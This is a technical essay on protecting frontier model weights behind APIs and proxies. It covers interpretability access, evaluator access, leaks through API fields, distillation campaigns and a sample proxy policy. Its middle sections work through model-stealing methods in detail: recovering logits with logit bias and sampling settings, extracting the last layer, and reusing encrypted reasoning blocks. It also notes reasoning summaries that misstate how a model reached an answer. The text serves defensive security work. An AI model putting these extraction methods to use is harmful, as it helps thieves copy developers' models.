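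Remote tools offer a partial solution. The 2025 paper *NNsight and NDIF* describes NNsight, an extension to PyTorch, a library many researchers use to build models. A researcher writes an experiment on their own computer, and NNsight turns it into a graph of operations at chosen points in the model. A shared service called NDIF runs the graph on its own machines and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving, according to the *NNsight and NDIF* project page.

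NDIF hosts open models, so it has not had to keep a frontier model secret. If researchers could save any value, they could read a weight matrix column by column, as described above. A closed developer would have to restrict which points researchers can overwrite and read, and how much they can save. It would also be running code submitted by users. A commenter on the Tinker post reports that NNsight's engineers saw little risk of malicious code because the system accepts only simple operations, but adds that it still has a much larger attack surface than an interface that accepts no code.

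The volume of data is another difficulty. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations. Another commenter on the Tinker post calculates that training one on a million activations of 10,000 numbers each requires 20 gigabytes of data. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, commonly need more than 500 million activations. At the same size per activation, that is more than 10 terabytes, which is larger than a 16-bit copy of Kimi K3. The finished probe, however, has only about 10,000 numbers and takes up about 20 kilobytes, so researchers who train it next to the model and export only the probe can stay well under an output cap.

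Keeping the activations on the server can also help protect a closed model from distillation. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) describes training smaller models to match a larger model's internal states as well as its logits. Someone with a large collection of exported activations could try the same approach on a closed model.

Researchers seem willing to work remotely. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European pilot of NNsight in which every participant wanted continued access, although models sometimes froze and limited bandwidth hindered some work. Speed is also improving. In its developers' tests on a single graphics processor, *vLLM Lens*, a tool for reading activations from very large open models, was 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives, though it is less flexible. It makes research on large models more practical, but a developer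 that keeps its weights private would have to add its own restrictions.

A remote interface could benefit researchers outside the leading companies. *NDIF* (2026) surveyed 184 interpretability studies and found a 40 percent performance gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, between the models researchers commonly study and frontier systems. The gap exists partly because frontier weights are closed, but also because large models are expensive and difficult to run.

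### What outside evaluators can see

Most outside evaluators currently get black-box access, which lets them query the model and read its answers but not look inside it, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Charnock and colleagues distinguish this from two deeper levels. Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, some activations and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access adds full activations, gradients and fine-tuning with a custom loss function. They argue that deeper access can uncover dangerous abilities that querying alone would miss, and that an API can provide some of this access while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

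*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the risk of model theft as medium for queries and high for reading a model's internals. The report draws on 39 experts and calls its ratings indicative. RUSI, a British think tank, published it with support from Google. It recommends interfaces limited to a defined evaluation task, environments that prevent exports, and credentials that expire automatically.

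Hurel and colleagues include the weights themselves in white-box access, but the white-box methods that Charnock and colleagues list do not include downloading them. A contract that promises "white-box access" could therefore be read as including a copy of the weights or not. A developer should list the permitted operations instead.

The strictest security rules also conflict with independent testing. At SL4, RAND bars third parties from the weights and the protected machines. Evaluators could write their own experiments and have the developer's staff run them on an isolated network, but they would have to trust the developer to run the tests faithfully.

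### Assigning seven groups to interfaces

Suppose a developer has one frontier model and is aiming for SL3. Its 30 interpretability researchers mostly study activations, but five of them need to inspect the weights directly. Six other employees are authorised to copy the weights. The developer could assign its interfaces as follows:

| Group | What it needs | Could repetition copy the weights? | Interface | Reason |
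|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public applications | Send text and receive text | Not directly, but answers can train an imitation | A: text in, tokens out | Customers don't need the model's internal numbers |
| Internal products | Send text and receive text | Not directly, but answers can train an imitation | A: the same proxy as customers | A separate staff API would give a hijacked account a way around the limits |
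| Fine-tuning researchers | Train the model with their own data and loss functions | Difficult, but outputs and gradients reveal something about the model | A: separate forward and gradient functions | The loss runs on the researcher's computer, and the updated weights stay on the server |
| Interpretability researchers | Read and alter activations with their own code; five also inspect weights | Yes, without a limit on output | B for 25 people, C for the other five | Most can export small results, and those who need the weights work in the isolated room |
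| Outside evaluators | Query versions without safety filters, and read log-probabilities and selected activations | Possibly, if they can choose any layer and export everything | A: functions for the agreed tests, with expiring credentials | Staff can run deeper tests for them under C, at some cost to independence |
| Operations staff | Restart, update and check servers | No, if no command can read the server's memory or weight files | A: a fixed list of commands | Repairing a server doesn't require reading the weights |
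| Stored copies | Restore a backup or supply a new data centre | A single copy is enough | No routine access; several people approve each copy | Six people can carry out a copy, well under RAND's ceiling of 20, but none of them can approve it alone |

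## What a request may ask for, and what the answers reveal

Customers and internal products need only the simplest interface, which takes text and returns tokens. Commercial APIs usually offer more. A request can include images, files and settings that control how the model chooses its words, and an answer can include numerical scores or an account of the model's reasoning. Each of these fields has legitimate uses, but each also reveals something about the model or adds code that an attacker could exploit, so a developer should decide separately whether to allow each one.

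### Eight fields and how to restrict them

The last column of this table suggests settings for a public API whose owner wants to keep the weights secret.

| Field | What developers use it for | What it exposes | Public setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Almost everything | The model's behaviour, and sometimes passages from its training data | Keep, with a length limit |
| Images and files | Reading scans, screenshots and documents | Complex decoding software that an attacker can target | Restrict to a few formats and sizes |
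| Temperature and other sampling settings | Making answers more predictable or more varied | Logits, through repeated sampling | Coarsen to a few presets |
| Seed | Repeating the same random choices in tests | Small differences between answers, free of random noise | Restrict to test accounts |
| Log-probabilities | Measuring how confident the model is | Precise numbers from the last layer | Drop, or give vetted customers a few rounded values |
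| Logit bias | Banning or favouring particular words | Logits the API would otherwise hide | Drop, and offer a short list of banned words |
| Visible reasoning | Checking how the model reached its answer | Worked solutions that are valuable for training | Summarise or hide |
| Fine-tuning | Adapting the model to a task | A way to train out safety refusals | Separate interface for approved customers |

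Text is the only part of a response that a developer can't remove, and it can reveal training data as well as the model's behaviour, because models memorise some of the data they are trained on. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave commercial models a passage from a book, asked for the continuation and compared it with the original. They didn't need logits or log-probabilities, but they did have to bypass the safety training of two of the models.

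Images and files need decoding software, which is often large and has to handle whatever a stranger sends. The PDF bug in the contract tool was an example. Image input also weakens one obstacle to copying a model, because pixels can change by a tiny amount and tokens can't. Researchers had copied small neural networks by changing the input very slightly and measuring how the output changed. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) explains that this method fails on language models partly because their input consists of tokens. The other obstacles it lists, such as the models' size and the limited precision of their outputs, still apply to models that accept images.

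Sampling settings can reveal logits even if the API returns no numbers. Dividing the softmax probabilities of two tokens leaves only the gap between their logits:

p_i / p_j = exp((z_i − z_j) / T)

An attacker can send the same prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of 1 and count the first token of each answer. If one token appears 881 times and another 119 times, the gap between their logits is about ln(881/119), or 2. A token whose logit is 10 below that of the most common token would appear only once for every 22,000 times the most common one did. At a temperature of 5, it would appear once for every seven. Carlini and colleagues warn that unrestricted control of temperature or top-k, which limits sampling to the k highest-scoring tokens, could leak logits through a series of queries. Offering only two or three presets would cover most uses and prevent attackers from choosing extreme values.

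A seed makes the server repeat the same random choices. This helps developers reproduce a bug, but few finished products need it. A seed also lets an attacker change one word of a prompt and know that chance did not cause the difference in the answer.

Fine-tuning belongs on a separate interface, like the one for the developer's own researchers, but approved customers should be able to choose only from a fixed set of loss functions.

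### How log-probabilities and logit bias revealed a layer

Before 2024, OpenAI and Google let customers combine log-probabilities with logit bias, a number they add to a token's logit to make that token more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues used this combination to copy the last layer of two OpenAI models.

The last layer turns the model's internal result into logits. For a prompt p, the earlier layers produce a hidden vector g(p), which is a list of h numbers. The last layer multiplies it by a matrix W that has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

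z = W g(p)

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. In LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, h is 8,192 and l is 32,000, so every list of 32,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 8,192 columns of W. If an attacker puts the logits from n prompts side by side in a matrix Q, then Q = WH, where H contains the n hidden vectors. The rank of Q, the number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed h. With enough varied prompts, it almost always equals h.

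Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and h = 2, and three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1).

| Token | Row of W (secret) | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An attacker sees only the three columns of logits. The column for prompt 3 equals prompt 2's column minus prompt 1's, so it adds nothing new, and neither would a column for a fourth prompt. The attacker counts the independent columns using singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a matrix into independent directions and gives the size of each. These sizes, called singular values, are about 8.95, 3.99 and 0. Two are above zero, so h is 2.

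Rounding errors in a real model turn the zeros into very small numbers, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the singular values. Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with h = 2,048. The number of large singular values grew with each prompt until it reached 2,048, then stayed there.

The attacker can also recover the layer itself from the same data, up to an unknown transformation. In the example, the first two columns of logits are W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix G, whose columns are the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker has the product WG but can't separate W from G, because a model with the last layer WG and the hidden vectors G⁻¹g(p) would produce the same logits. On a real model, the decomposition combines the logits from many prompts to estimate such a product more accurately.

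No commercial API the researchers knew of returned all the logits. The OpenAI models they attacked gave log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, and a log-probability is the logit minus a term that depends on all the other logits. Logit bias solved both problems. The researchers took the likeliest token R as a reference, added a large bias B to four other tokens to lift them into the top five, and compared the log-probabilities y. The shared term cancels out:

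z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

For prompt 1 in the example, token C has a logit of 3 and token D a logit of 0. With a bias of 10 on D, the log-probability of C is 7 lower than D's, and adding the bias to −7 recovers the original gap of 3. Each request revealed four more logits, so a full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 requests.

Withholding log-probabilities would have slowed the attack without stopping it. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the bias required shows how far the token's logit was below the highest one. The researchers' most precise version of this method needed about 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returned the top five log-probabilities.

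With OpenAI's permission, they attacked five of its models:

| OpenAI model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that every value of h was correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 values. The researchers copied the last layer of only two models, ada and babbage, checked the copies against the real weights, and deleted the data.

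The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B it has about 262 million weights (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4 percent of the total. An attacker would not fully recover even these, because the matrix G has 67 million unknown entries. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the next layer, since the rest of the model is nonlinear. The hidden dimension h may be more useful to a competitor, because it gives a clue to the model's overall size.

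Later work has refined the attack. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows how to reduce the unknown transformation to a rotation, using the fact that the logits lie on an ellipsoid. No number of queries can determine the rotation, and the paper does not suggest that an outsider could copy a whole large model this way. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) covers APIs that return only the K highest scores, which is closer to what customers get now.

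### What providers changed

After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Log-probabilities are still available, but according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), common APIs return at most 20 output probabilities.

Most of the remedies that Carlini and colleagues considered take something away from honest customers. Without logit bias, customers can't use it to force an answer into a fixed format or imitate the effect of fine-tuning. Random noise in the logits can make the model less useful. To cap logit-bias requests for each prompt, the provider would have to pool records of all its users' queries, because an attacker could otherwise spread the requests over several accounts. Adding fake dimensions to the last layer has almost no effect on users and makes the model look wider than it is. The researchers used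 this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024. It misleads the attacker about the model's size but leaves the logits available.

For existing APIs, a good compromise is to ban requests that use both logit bias and log-probabilities. Customers keep both features, and the attack becomes about ten times as expensive. A new API can let customers list tokens to ban instead of offering logit bias. That list should be short, and the API should not return log-probabilities with it. Otherwise, an attacker could ban the most likely tokens and read the log-probabilities of the next ones.

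### Distillation from ordinary text

Distillation needs none of these numbers. A company sends many prompts x to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves each answer y. It then trains its own model, the student, to reduce this loss:

L = − Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here q is the probability the student assigns to the next token of the teacher's answer. The loss is low when the student would probably have generated the same text. The student can differ from the teacher in size and architecture, and it ends up with its own weights.

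Distillation is more effective when the student can train on a record of the teacher's reasoning, because it can learn the intermediate steps. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 10,000 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. A small open model trained on the answers alone solved 68.4 percent of a set of maths problems. Adding reasoning that another model had guessed from the answers and the API's reasoning summaries raised this to 76.0 percent. The experiment covers one small student and one subject, but it suggests that summaries still help an imitator.

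### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together, the companies made over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of these exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

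By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) names seven companies and gives volumes for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
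| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Alibaba's requests made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, and Anthropic believes that Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its Qwen models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, passed Claude's answers back and kept some of the exchanges for training. Some of these customers sent passwords and confidential documents without knowing that another company would receive them. Forwarded requests are hard to recognise by their content because real customers wrote them.

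Google found over 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce that ability in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and reduced the risk. OpenAI described similar activity in a letter to a US congressional committee on 12 February. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reach its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. In another part of the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI writes that Chinese companies have moved on from collecting reasoning and now combine synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and further training on preferred answers.

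Anthropic detected the campaigns mainly by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts sent similar requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Prompts that looked harmless on their own arrived tens of thousands of times with small variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. To identify the companies, Anthropic used IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with that company's product plans.

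### How strong the evidence is

The US government supports the accusations. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names six of them and describes distillation as the core of their AI development. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of building an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models. Gokce (2026), in *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*, reports that China's foreign ministry responded by attributing the country's progress to its own strength in science and technology.

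The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered questions about the February accusations when Fox News published its story, and Alibaba did not immediately respond in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson says distillation is common practice and that American companies distil Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions a report that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Kimi K2.5 is an open model, though, so this would not have required false accounts or stolen keys.

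*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, objects that the American agencies gave no evidence. The criticism has some force, and some of the agencies' details don't fit together. They say DeepSeek did the distillation for two of its models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models it used. They also accuse Moonshot of taking significant data from Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's own account of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus, an older line of models, but not Fable.

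Anthropic's reports are more specific, but outsiders can't check the metadata behind them. The company competes with the firms it accuses and uses the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Panfilov and colleagues offer a small piece of independent evidence. They started Kimi K3's reasoning with a short fragment of Claude's, and Kimi's answers became closer to Claude's in style, in some cases matching them almost word for word. Training on Claude's answers could explain this, but a capable model might also continue in the style of the fragment without such training.

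Reports from several companies make it likely that large-scale collection took place. It is less certain how much the Chinese models gained from it. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, calls the gains substantial but accepts that the company can't measure them precisely.

### Hiding the reasoning

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hid or summarised their models' reasoning. They returned the full version to the customer as an encrypted block instead of storing it, and the customer's software sent the block back with the next message so that the model could continue.

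Panfilov and colleagues found that the providers did not tie these blocks to the account or conversation they came from, and often not to the model either. This let the researchers recover hidden reasoning from all three companies' models as readable text. On 120 programming problems, the length of the recovered text closely matched the amount of reasoning the providers reported. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek used the same weakness. Another researcher had warned the providers in May that blocks could be reused, but reports that they did not acknowledge a security problem. By August, the providers had blocked the attack that Panfilov and colleagues used.

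A developer can avoid this weakness by keeping the reasoning on its own servers and giving the customer only a random reference number. This takes more storage and makes the service more complex. Alternatively, the developer can tie each block of reasoning to one account, conversation and model, but then customers may have trouble switching models or shortening a long conversation. Anthropic took a step in this direction with Fable 5.1 by preventing new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that came before a piece of reasoning. Some providers also offer to delete the reasoning after each answer, which leaves nothing to steal later but means the model can't refer back to it.

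Hiding a model's reasoning from customers can lead them to publish private information they cannot see. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 sessions that developers had published online and decoded the encrypted blocks of reasoning in them. In 328 sessions, or 4.9 percent, the reasoning contained private information such as passwords, access keys or personal details. Some of it appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Because the developers could not read the blocks, they could have removed this information only by deleting the blocks.

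Summaries can also mislead someone checking how a model reached its answer. In one case, the summary showed Claude working through a geometry problem step by step, but the full reasoning began with the model recognising the problem and stating the answer from memory. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider showing the full reasoning of older models, which competitors have less reason to copy.

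### Quotas and linked accounts

The proxy can enforce a quota on each account, but this would have done little against these campaigns. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, more than 3,500 accounts averaged fewer than 860 each. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Any quota low enough to stop that would make the service useless for ordinary customers.

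Quotas work better when they apply to a whole group of linked accounts. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them before it acts, because when accounts are banned one at a time, new ones replace them. The American agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. They also want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, since one campaign can be spread thinly across several of them.

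Linking accounts produces false alarms. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to distillation campaigns. A detector that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 4,500 fraudulent accounts and 9,950 innocent ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be innocent. Automated testing, large classroom projects and companies whose staff share one network could look suspicious. A flag justifies a closer look or a temporary limit, but not an automatic ban.

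### Identity checks and altered answers

Anthropic can ask customers it finds suspicious to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security researchers, because fraudulent accounts often used these routes. Honest customers in those groups must now do more before they can start, and some may have good reasons not to hand over identity documents.

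Identity checks also miss several of the methods in Anthropic's reports. A stolen access key belongs to a real customer who may already have passed the check. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company with no obvious link to itself and used it to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A check on the shell company's documents might find nothing wrong.

The American agencies recommend a more aggressive measure, subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. This would make the stolen data less valuable without alerting the thief, but the agencies also report that the Chinese companies already test answers for such countermeasures. An open refusal is safer for paying customers, because altered answers could seriously harm a customer flagged by mistake. If the provider wrongly flagged the lawyer's contract tool, the lawyer could receive a summary with a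 deliberate error and have no way of knowing.

A developer should apply the same restrictions to all its models. Panfilov and colleagues recovered the reasoning of strong models using weaker ones from the same company. Anthropic saw Zhipu give up on Fable's computer-security abilities and turn to the older Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model, because Zhipu's staff thought those had weaker safeguards.

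### Why useful answers still teach

Some distillers never contact the developer. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that recorded their users' conversations with Claude. The users had asked ordinary questions and received ordinary answers, so their requests would not have triggered a quota or detector. Contracts can forbid resellers to keep transcripts, but they only work if the resellers comply.

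An imitator also does not need a complete set of answers. Anthropic's own research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or computer security even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Shah and colleagues had suggested that safety refusals might keep the most dangerous capabilities out of an imitation. The second finding makes this less likely, because general reasoning ability carries over to subjects the teacher model never discussed.

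Removing logit bias from an API blocks one way of extracting a model's last layer without making the customer's text any worse. Distillation is harder to prevent, because a good summary of a contract can also be used to train another model to summarise contracts. A developer can make such examples slower and more expensive to collect, or limit who can buy the model's answers. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is available to the general public.

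## Building the proxy between applications and the model

Once a developer has decided which fields to allow and how much each customer may use, it needs a program to enforce those decisions. Google's Tool Proxy does this for administrative commands. This section uses the example of the lawyer's contract tool, which may send text to one model and get text back.

### One request, step by step

1. The proxy authenticates the application. The contract tool presents a certificate that expires within a day, so a stolen copy soon stops working.
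2. The proxy authenticates the end user. The tool attaches a token that its login service signed when the lawyer logged in, and the proxy checks the signature and expiry time.
3. The proxy checks that this application may use this model and this operation.
4. It parses the request against a strict schema, a list of the permitted fields with the type and size of each.
5. It refuses the request if there is any field that the schema doesn't list.
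6. It applies the quotas. Before forwarding anything, it deducts the longest answer the request allows, and it gives back the unused part later. Otherwise, 50 simultaneous requests could all pass on the same remaining allowance.
7. It writes a log entry.
8. It builds a new message from the values it has parsed, adds a random request number and the caller's identity, and sends the message to the inference server.
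9. When a reply arrives, the proxy looks for its number among the open requests and discards the reply if there is no match.
10. It checks that the reply is plain text within the size limit, returns it to the application and closes the request.

The proxy authenticates callers before parsing their requests so that only those with a valid credential can send anything to the parser. The proxy writes a new message in step 8 because two programs can read the same bytes differently. If a request contains `max_tokens` twice, for example, the proxy might check one value and the server might use the other.

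The user's token is weaker evidence than the application's certificate. If another company runs the contract tool, the model's developer has to trust that company's login service, and anyone who takes over that service can create fake users. The proxy therefore needs a quota for the whole application as well as one for each user.

### A policy and two requests

A policy for the contract tool could look like this:

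```
default: refuse everything not allowed below

application "contract-tool"
  user token:    signed by the tool's login service, not expired
  model:         "model-a"
  operation:     "generate_text"
  fields:
    text         required, at most 200,000 bytes
    max_tokens   required, whole number from 1 to 2,000
    style        optional, "precise" or "varied"
  other fields:  refuse
  daily quota:   5,000,000 output tokens for the application
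                 50,000 output tokens for each user
  reply:         plain text, at most 16,000 bytes, within 120 seconds
  log:           sizes and decisions, no text

test: text, max_tokens 1,000              -> ALLOW
test: text, max_tokens 1,000, logprobs 5  -> REFUSE
```

Suppose the lawyer submits a contract of 90,000 bytes and the tool asks for a "precise" summary of at most 1,000 tokens. The certificate and token are valid, the policy permits the model and operation, and all three fields fit the schema. The lawyer has used 12,000 tokens today, so the proxy raises the count to 13,000 and forwards the request. The summary is 780 tokens long. The proxy matches it to the open request, checks it, lowers the count to 12,780 and returns the text.

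Suppose an attacker has taken over the contract tool and sends the same request with one more field, `logprobs: 5`, to get the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. The certificate and the logged-in user's token are genuine, and the request passes the first three steps. But the schema has no such field, so the proxy rejects the request and the inference server never receives it. The log entry is also a useful alarm, because the tool's own software never requests log-probabilities.

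The proxy in front of a model is there to offer less than the inference software can do. If it ignored unknown fields and passed requests on unchanged, a customer could request log-probabilities and get them from any inference software that supports them. Google recommends that a safe proxy offer the same API as the system behind it, so that users notice no difference, but that advice doesn't suit a model. Restricting the API also means that new features won't work for customers until someone adds them to the policy.

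### No reply without a request

AWS's Nitro components never start a connection, and a model's proxy can enforce a similar rule by letting data leave the inference server only in reply to an open request. For each open request, the proxy stores the request number, the caller's connection, the deadline and the number of bytes still allowed, and it accepts only one complete reply. An attacker's program on the server then can't send a file without an open request, answer the same request twice or keep sending after the request has closed. The rule also keeps a software fault from delivering one customer's summary to another.

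The rule works only if data can leave the server solely through its replies. *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, by GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy servers to study attacks, describes a way around it. Some of the decoys ran Ollama, a program for hosting models, and someone sent them the addresses of fake model libraries to make them connect to outside machines. GreyNoise thinks security researchers or bounty hunters were probably responsible, but a thief could use the same trick. A firewall should therefore stop the inference server from opening connections, and the schema should accept the contents of a file but not a link to it, so that nothing behind the proxy has to fetch anything.

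The rule doesn't stop an attacker who controls the server and also has a customer account. Each request from that account allows a reply, which the attacker can fill with pieces of the weights. Under the policy above, the contract tool can receive 2,500 full-length replies a day, or 40 megabytes. At that rate, copying the 1.56-terabyte Kimi K3 download would take about 107 years. With 1,000 accounts under the same limit, it would take 39 days, so the number of linked accounts matters as much as the limit on each one.

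### When a check fails

When one of a proxy's checks breaks, the proxy can either refuse the request or let it through. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes a flaw that let requests through in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway that lets applications call many companies' models through one interface. The flaw was in the part of LiteLLM that connects AI agents to outside tools. When the check of a caller's token failed, the software created a user record with no restrictions, so any token, even the single letter "x", gave full access to this part. Attackers tried "x" on Wiz's decoys. Code that refuses requests by default and allows them only after a successful check would have prevented this.

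If the proxy refuses every request whenever a check can't run, a small fault can stop the whole service. Google's cloud outage in June 2025 began with a fault in the software that checks requests. A developer can decide separately for each check whether the proxy should keep serving requests without it. The proxy can't safely continue without checking identity, permission or format. If the quota database is unreachable, though, the proxy could give each application a small fixed allowance for a few minutes. If the log store is down, the proxy could keep entries on its own disk and start refusing requests when the disk is full. An attacker might cause such a fault on purpose, so the emergency allowance has to be too small to make that worthwhile.

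### One proxy or several layers

A single proxy is easier to run and exposes customers' text to fewer programs. But the program that faces the internet must handle encryption, floods of traffic and malformed requests, which takes a lot of code. A developer can put this work in an outer layer and leave the policy, the schema and the matching of replies to a small inner proxy next to the inference server. Someone who breaks into the outer layer can then send the model only what the inner proxy allows.

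The inner proxy has to verify the caller's certificate and token itself. If it accepts whatever identity the outer layer reports, an attacker who breaks into the outer layer can pose as any customer. The two layers should also run different software, because a bug in shared software could open both.

### What to log

For every request, including refused ones, the proxy should log the time, the application, a pseudonym for the user, the model, the operation, the policy version, the sizes of the request and reply, and the decision with its reason. The log contains none of the contract, but investigators can use it to find out which accounts an attacker used and how much text left the system.

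Investigators may also want to know what the attacker asked for. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes attackers who used stolen AWS credentials to run several organisations' AI models. AWS's default logs left out prompts and answers, and none of the organisations had switched on full logging, so they couldn't tell what the attackers were doing. The security company Permiso then leaked its own test key with full logging on, and in two days recorded more than 75,000 successful model calls, almost all for sexual role play.

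But keeping everyone's text gives thieves something else to steal. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA* reports that Together AI, a model-hosting company, said an AI coding agent had exposed one of its GitHub credentials. An outsider used the credential to download samples of customers' prompts that Together AI had stored in June and July 2026. Keeping fewer samples for a shorter time would have reduced the damage. Logs of responses may also hold working GitHub tokens. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that LiteLLM found the coding tool Claude Code sometimes includes a user's token in a response.

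Security software can cause a leak by acting on what it reads. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports MiniMax's explanation, given in November 2026, that its monitoring had copied web links from some forwarded requests into a security log and automatically opened some of them. Some of the links came from requests marked for zero data retention, a setting that is supposed to keep a provider from storing the text. MiniMax has since turned off the monitoring on the affected routes and deleted the links. A proxy's monitoring should never open a link from a customer's text, because the link may lead to a private document or work only once.

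A reasonable compromise is to log sizes and decisions for every request and keep text only for those a misuse detector flags. The proxy can encrypt that text with a public key, so that an attacker who hijacks the proxy can't read what it has already stored. Two people should have to approve each decryption, and the text should be deleted after a fixed number of days. Detecting distillation may require comparing more text, and the developer should tell customers if it does this.

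### Checking a reply while it streams

Most chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it. At 50 tokens a second, a 1,000-token summary takes 20 seconds to write. If the proxy waits for the complete text, the user sees nothing until then. If it releases blocks of 100 tokens, the first words appear after two seconds. But if a check then finds a problem in the sixth block, the application already has 500 tokens that the proxy can't take back.

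The proxy can still enforce the size limit when replies are streamed, by counting bytes as they pass and cutting the reply off at the limit. But streaming weakens checks that need the whole answer. The contract tool can tolerate a short delay for these checks, and a developer could hold answers from suspicious accounts until they are complete and checked. The proxy should also release blocks of equal size at regular intervals, since an attacker who controls the server could otherwise encode data in the blocks' length and timing.

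### Who can change the policy, and who can go around it

The team that builds an application shouldn't be able to loosen the policy that restricts it. A separate security team should own the policy, and two people should approve each change. The sample requests at the end of the policy file help catch changes that loosen it. Google's Tool Proxy file contains a command that must pass, but a model's policy also needs requests that must fail. If someone edits the schema so that the log-probabilities request succeeds, the test fails and the system rejects the new policy.

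Applications must also have no other route to the inference server. The network should let only the proxy's machines connect to it, and the server should accept only the proxy's certificate. Then one mistake in the firewall doesn't expose the model. Google also keeps a list on its side of the connection that specifies which callers may use which operations. An inference server could keep a similar list with one entry per application, as a second check on the identity the proxy passes along. The same restrictions must cover status pages, test ports and old servers that are still running.

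### Flaws that testers find

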